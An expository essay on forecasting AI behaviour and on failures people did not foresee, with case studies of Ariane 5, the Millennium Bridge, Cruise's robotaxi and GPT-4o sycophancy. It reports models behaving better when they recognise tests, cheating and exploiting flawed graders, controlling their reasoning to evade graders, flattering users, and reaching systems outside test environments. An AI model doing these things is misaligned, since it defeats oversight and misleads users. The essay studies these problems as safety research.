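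Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Third, they looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the answer would be overseen or graded.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
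|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84–76% |

The copy that classified the conversations relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model. The table shows how large the difference can be between recognising a test when asked and thinking about it unprompted.

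The simulated conversations look very much like real ones on these measures, but the test was easier than an actual forecast. GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had written the earlier answers. In a forecast, the new model continues conversations containing another model's answers, and it might notice the difference. OpenAI later reported extremely low metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol continued other models' conversations, which is reassuring, but that measure covers only what the model writes in its reasoning.

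Newer models tend to recognise tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. A test that seems realistic to one model may therefore not seem so to the next.

### How recognition changes behaviour

A model may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching. Hobbhahn reports experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it.

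Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, may be another example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it tasks that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it.

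Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a set of such traps. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw. The post suggests that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 and differs mainly in avoiding recognisable traps. If so, its good score on the traps is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work. The post describes a few days' research and calls its findings very tentative.

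Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction at OpenAI. All six models did worse in safety tests than in similar real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

The researchers then tested whether such ideas affect behaviour. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially lowered the rate. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultancy's account of the study, gives figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% of the time when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection.

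Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user does not want. An agent that expects this may reasonably treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it. Its low score would then come from misunderstanding the situation, and might not mean that the agent is careless about warnings in general.

The experiment shows that a stated purpose can change behaviour, but it does not prove that mistaken guesses cause the whole gap between tests and real use. Tests and real tasks may also differ in difficulty or in how clearly they present a warning. Hsu and Arnesen say only that awareness of the purpose "may explain" the gap.

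Other research also suggests that the purpose a model attributes to a test matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes at least two kinds of evaluation awareness that are linked to behaviour in opposite ways. Models that took a prompt for a test of their abilities were more likely to comply with it. A single figure for how often a model recognises tests would combine the two kinds, so it could fall even if the kind that matters for safety stayed the same. The evidence is correlational, so the type of prompt could influence both the model's awareness and its behaviour.

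*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. In the hazardous tasks, three models with published weights behaved unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate was 24% with such a mention and 39% without. Yet awareness of being tested did not seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse to pour a liquid, but then decided the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured it.

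The disagreement is partly about what "recognition" means. When a model classifies a prompt as a test, its behaviour still depends on what it infers the tester wants. This could explain why Hsu and Arnesen found no effect from merely mentioning an evaluation, while peralice found a large one from a line that also specified what the benchmark measured. The models and tasks also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

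A developer therefore cannot correct a test score for evaluation awareness by adding or subtracting a standard amount. She has to measure the effect for the particular model and test, for example by running the test with and without a statement of its purpose in the prompt. This method is imperfect because such a statement may affect the model's behaviour differently from the model's own inference that it is probably being tested.

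cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for not doing enough of this. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, it judged that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. That is a fair complaint, since a reader needs to know the direction before deciding how far to trust the audit.

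### Where deployment simulation works

The method works best for failures that are fairly common in familiar kinds of use. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a billion messages, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times.

Simulations will usually miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have about a 90% chance of missing. They suggest testing risky conversations more often, then correcting for having oversampled them. Neither this nor extrapolating from near misses would help if the failure depends on a kind of request that does not appear in the old conversations.

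New abilities are hard to test by replaying conversations with an older model. If the old model could not work on a task for days, few people will have asked it to, so their conversations will not show what the new model does after days of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release of a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access.

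The method also depends on graders being able to read and trust the model's reasoning, because some misbehaviour, such as stating something the model has reasoned to be untrue, is hard to detect from the answer alone. OpenAI tests whether models can control their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 1.3% of cases with reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both figures are low, but a model that could do this reliably might also be able to hide a lie from the grader.

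A forecast can be checked only against the behaviour of a released model. If a simulation predicts something alarming, the developer should delay or change the model, and nobody will find out whether the original prediction was right. The published record therefore consists of forecasts that did not stop a release, and may not show how accurate the method is for a model that behaves much worse.

Nearly all this evidence comes from one company's studies of its own models. Anyone can replay WildChat, but only OpenAI can compare the results with what happened in ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts easier to trust by registering them and reporting the failures. An outside evaluator with access to a sample of the private conversations could add to that trust by rerunning the grader and checking its verdicts by hand. Other companies could test the method on their own models by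 publishing forecasts.

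## Accidents and surprises examined case by case

OpenAI could check its forecasts because it had written them down before looking at the results. Most accidents have no recorded forecast, so investigators have to reconstruct what people knew beforehand. They can still ask whether anyone could have named the outcome in advance, and whether more data or computation would have revealed it.

### A rocket with its predecessor's software

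On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a single number.

Two identical units measured the rocket's motion, one active and one in reserve. The software in each unit copied a value related to horizontal speed into a space that could only hold numbers up to 32,767. When the value grew too large, the reserve unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

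The software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal speed builds up only a fifth as fast. The calculation that failed helped to align the unit before launch and had no purpose in flight. Engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 countdown could restart quickly if it stopped in its last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it.

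The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. More Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the mistake, since that rocket could not produce a value large enough to cause the error. But the engineers could have found it without a difficult calculation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight would have revealed the fault, and a simulation after the accident reproduced it.

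Neither ignorance, uncertainty nor complexity explains the accident. The project had both the new trajectory and the old code, but the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the code against it. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. The Board considered the arguments for this decision technically valid but the decision itself risky.

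The reserve unit was useless because it ran the same software. Its designers had prepared for random hardware faults, and switching to a second unit is a good response to those.

### A footbridge that swayed with its walkers

London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at once. Large groups made it sway sideways so much that many people held on to the balustrades, and it closed two days later. Its vertical movements were within the predicted limits, according to *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the structure.

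Arup then measured how people walk on moving surfaces, both in laboratories and on the bridge. The average sideways force from each walker, F, was proportional to the sideways velocity of the bridge, V:

F = K × V

Here K is a constant. Because the force acts in the direction of the motion, each walker cancels some of the bridge's damping, the loss of energy that makes swaying die away. Suppose one walker cancels 1/200 of it. With 190 walkers, 5% of the damping remains and swaying still dies away, but with 210, any slight sway will grow until people can no longer walk normally. A bridge could therefore carry crowds just below the critical size for decades without any warning.

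Arup believed the walkers fell into step with the bridge. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that the swaying starts without such synchronisation. On a still deck, two people who push equally hard to opposite sides cancel each other out. If the deck moves left, the leftward push grows and the rightward push shrinks, so the net push is to the left. On this account, people walk in step because the bridge is already swaying. Extra damping works under both explanations, so the repair did not depend on which was right. Arup added 37 dampers, which work like shock absorbers, and other devices to limit vertical movement. The bridge reopened in 2002.

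Bridge design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) described the cause as "previously unrecognised". However, Belykh and colleagues list 13 cases dated before 2000 of bridges moving under people's feet. One of these bridges, the Auckland Harbour Bridge, was filmed swaying under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975.

The limit here was the designers' own ignorance, since others had already seen the effect and written about it. More computing would not have helped, because their calculations left out how walkers respond to a moving deck, and neither would more observations of small crowds. Even a designer who had read the earlier reports would have faced uncertainty because, according to Ingenia, none of them gave the force per walker, which Arup had to measure. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, by Low and Burnton, later showed other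 engineers how to allow for the effect.

### A robotaxi that moved off again

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in a legal filing by Cruise (2024), its cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian. That accident happened on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into a robotaxi's path.

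Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the law firm's account with a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing against the signal |
| −4.8 | The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the other car are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
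| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | It stops, and about a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The pedestrian struck by Cruise's robotaxi was badly injured but survived. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise's staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her. Koopman replies that the car had plenty of warning that something dangerous was happening in the next lane.

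The dragging is much harder to excuse. Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software could either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on the type of collision. The designers therefore knew that moving was sometimes wrong. They could have written down "after a collision, there may be a person under the car" without foreseeing the other car's part in the accident.

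How often the software would make this mistake was uncertain. After about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, five million miles of driving would have had a 61% to 95% chance of including no such collision, so the clean record was weak evidence. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, the same defect would cause between about three and 27 such collisions.

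The simulations show that Cruise could have learned much about the risk before an accident, although searching was easier once the company knew what to look for. Koopman suggests that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff to check the scene, a remedy that doesn't depend on predicting the accident. Waiting would sometimes block traffic, which San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for, but a short delay seems worth accepting to avoid dragging somebody.

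### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. The model generally did well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests looked mostly for harm by malicious users. Some experienced staff who chatted with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because the trial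 users had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. This combined effect would have been hard to calculate in advance, so complexity played a part. But OpenAI could have tested the finished model directly for flattery before releasing it.

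Unlike calculator hacking, flattery was a known kind of failure before GPT-4o's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, but OpenAI did not measure it before release. The remaining limit on prediction was uncertainty about how often the model would flatter people. More trial users would not have reduced that uncertainty much, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating that it had used in training. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would do well in such a trial.

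### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his account, these systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine into a large one.

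Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more connections. Managers also face a dilemma, because staff need the freedom to improvise when a complex system behaves unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires strict central control.

Ariane 5 fits this description fairly well. A leftover launch-preparation routine disabled the guidance system, and a precautionary shutdown switched off two healthy units almost at once. The Millennium Bridge fits badly, because its walkers could stop and its owners could close it. Cruise's car was tightly coupled only because its designers had let it move again without waiting for anyone. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o, but the new one had reached all its users within two days. Even a test may be more closely connected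 to the outside world than its designers intend. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the intended test environment.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is about whether some accident will occur, so it can hold even if people could have prevented each of these. Suppose a system has 1,000 independent hazards, and its engineers have a 99.9% chance of catching each one. The chance that they miss at least one is about 63%. Whichever hazard they miss, investigators could truthfully say that an ordinary check should have caught it.

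A better objection is that Perrow's thesis is hard to test, because he gave no accident rate that would disprove it. If a complex, tightly coupled system has run for decades without a disaster, its critics can always say that the disaster has not happened yet.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, took the more optimistic view that some organisations run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Staff there report small errors, train constantly and check each other's work. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The researchers took this as evidence that an organisation can combine central rules with local freedom.

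Such habits might have changed the result at OpenAI, where the measurements did not confirm experienced testers' doubts. They would also have helped Cruise after its accident. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over, but the company's crisis team in San Francisco did not share the news of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. By then Cruise had told the press that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

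The Ariane accident is harder to explain as carelessness. Partners at several levels had agreed on which variables to protect, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board praised the programme's engineering and documents. The programme also had no earlier flights of the rocket to learn from, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew can practise the same landing thousands of times.

In 2009, Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, and several colleagues criticised both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Leveson and her colleagues also thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because designers can remove hazards and loosen the coupling instead of only adding backups. They argued that the organisations the Berkeley group admired owe some of their success to such design.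 For instance, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

The four cases strongly support the distinction between reliability and safety. Ariane 5's guidance units followed their specification when they shut down. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, no part of the Millennium Bridge broke, and GPT-4o had learned what its training rewarded. More reliable parts would not have prevented any of these failures. But a weakness of Leveson's approach is that analysts can always find some missing safety rule after an accident. To show that the approach predicts accidents, they have to find the rule beforehand.

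### Knowledge that nobody used

In each case, useful knowledge already existed about something that people failed to foresee or called unforeseeable. The Ariane project had the rocket's trajectory, and OpenAI had its testers' doubts and long discussions of flattery. Earlier reports had described swaying bridges. Cruise could estimate the risk from its driving data and a simulator, and its car's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time the car was dragging her.

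Failing to use such knowledge is an organisational failure, and it needs different remedies from the three limits. A larger sample or a faster computer will not help if nobody compares two documents. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended listing every hidden assumption in the code, putting the trajectory into the specifications, and having outside reviewers examine the arguments themselves instead of just confirming that the checks had been done. OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the measurements looked good.

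A company can also benefit from calling an accident unpredictable. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road after the dragging by calling it an "extremely rare event". Earlier that year, after a Cruise car hit a bus, he had called that problem "exceptionally rare" too, according to The Robot Report.

Both descriptions may have been accurate, but a company can still regularly have accidents of kinds that are each exceptionally rare. If two kinds of crash had each occurred once in about five million miles, the Good-Turing estimate would be one new kind every 2.5 million miles. Two cases are far too few for a precise figure, and there may well have been others.

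### What case reports cannot show

All these judgements benefit from hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened. In a further experiment, they did so even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

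The thirteen swaying bridges were spread over 150 years and several countries, and an engineer in the 1990s would have had to pick them out from reports of every other odd thing bridges do. They look like an obvious warning only once somebody has put them in a list. Similarly, if the Ariane rocket had flown safely, the engineers' decision to leave three variables unprotected would have looked like a sensible way to save computing time. Only one of the three caused the accident.

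Successful predictions rarely lead to an investigation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board mentions that reviews in a programme of this size deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", but its report is about the one those reviews missed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, but does not report whether testers also had misgivings about the harmless ones. If testers had misgivings every time, their doubts about the April update did not distinguish it from the others.

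Case reports also leave out the times when nothing went wrong. Nobody can calculate the risk of reusing old software from one explosion without knowing how often engineers have reused software safely. Even a fuller count of incidents may not be enough to establish a rate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US road safety regulator closed its investigation of Cruise, mentions 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, and three caused injuries. The summary omits the miles driven, so nobody can work out accidents per mile from these numbers. The injury count is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's description of the October accident as its first pedestrian injury, though the two may cover different periods or cars.

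Investigators' ties to the companies involved can also affect their accounts. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The firm did not interview the regulators whom Cruise had briefed, and it left others to assess the safety of the cars. OpenAI investigated itself and Arup's engineers wrote about their own bridge, so both knew the details best but also had reputations to protect.

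Developers could make future cases more informative by recording testers' doubts before every release, including the releases that go well. Suppose testers have doubts about ten of 50 updates, and two of those ten turn out badly, compared with one of the other 40. The failure rate would be 20% for updates that testers doubted and 2.5% for the rest. Three failures would be too few to establish that testers' doubts predict failure, but a developer with those figures would have a much better reason to delay an update when testers have slight doubts about it.
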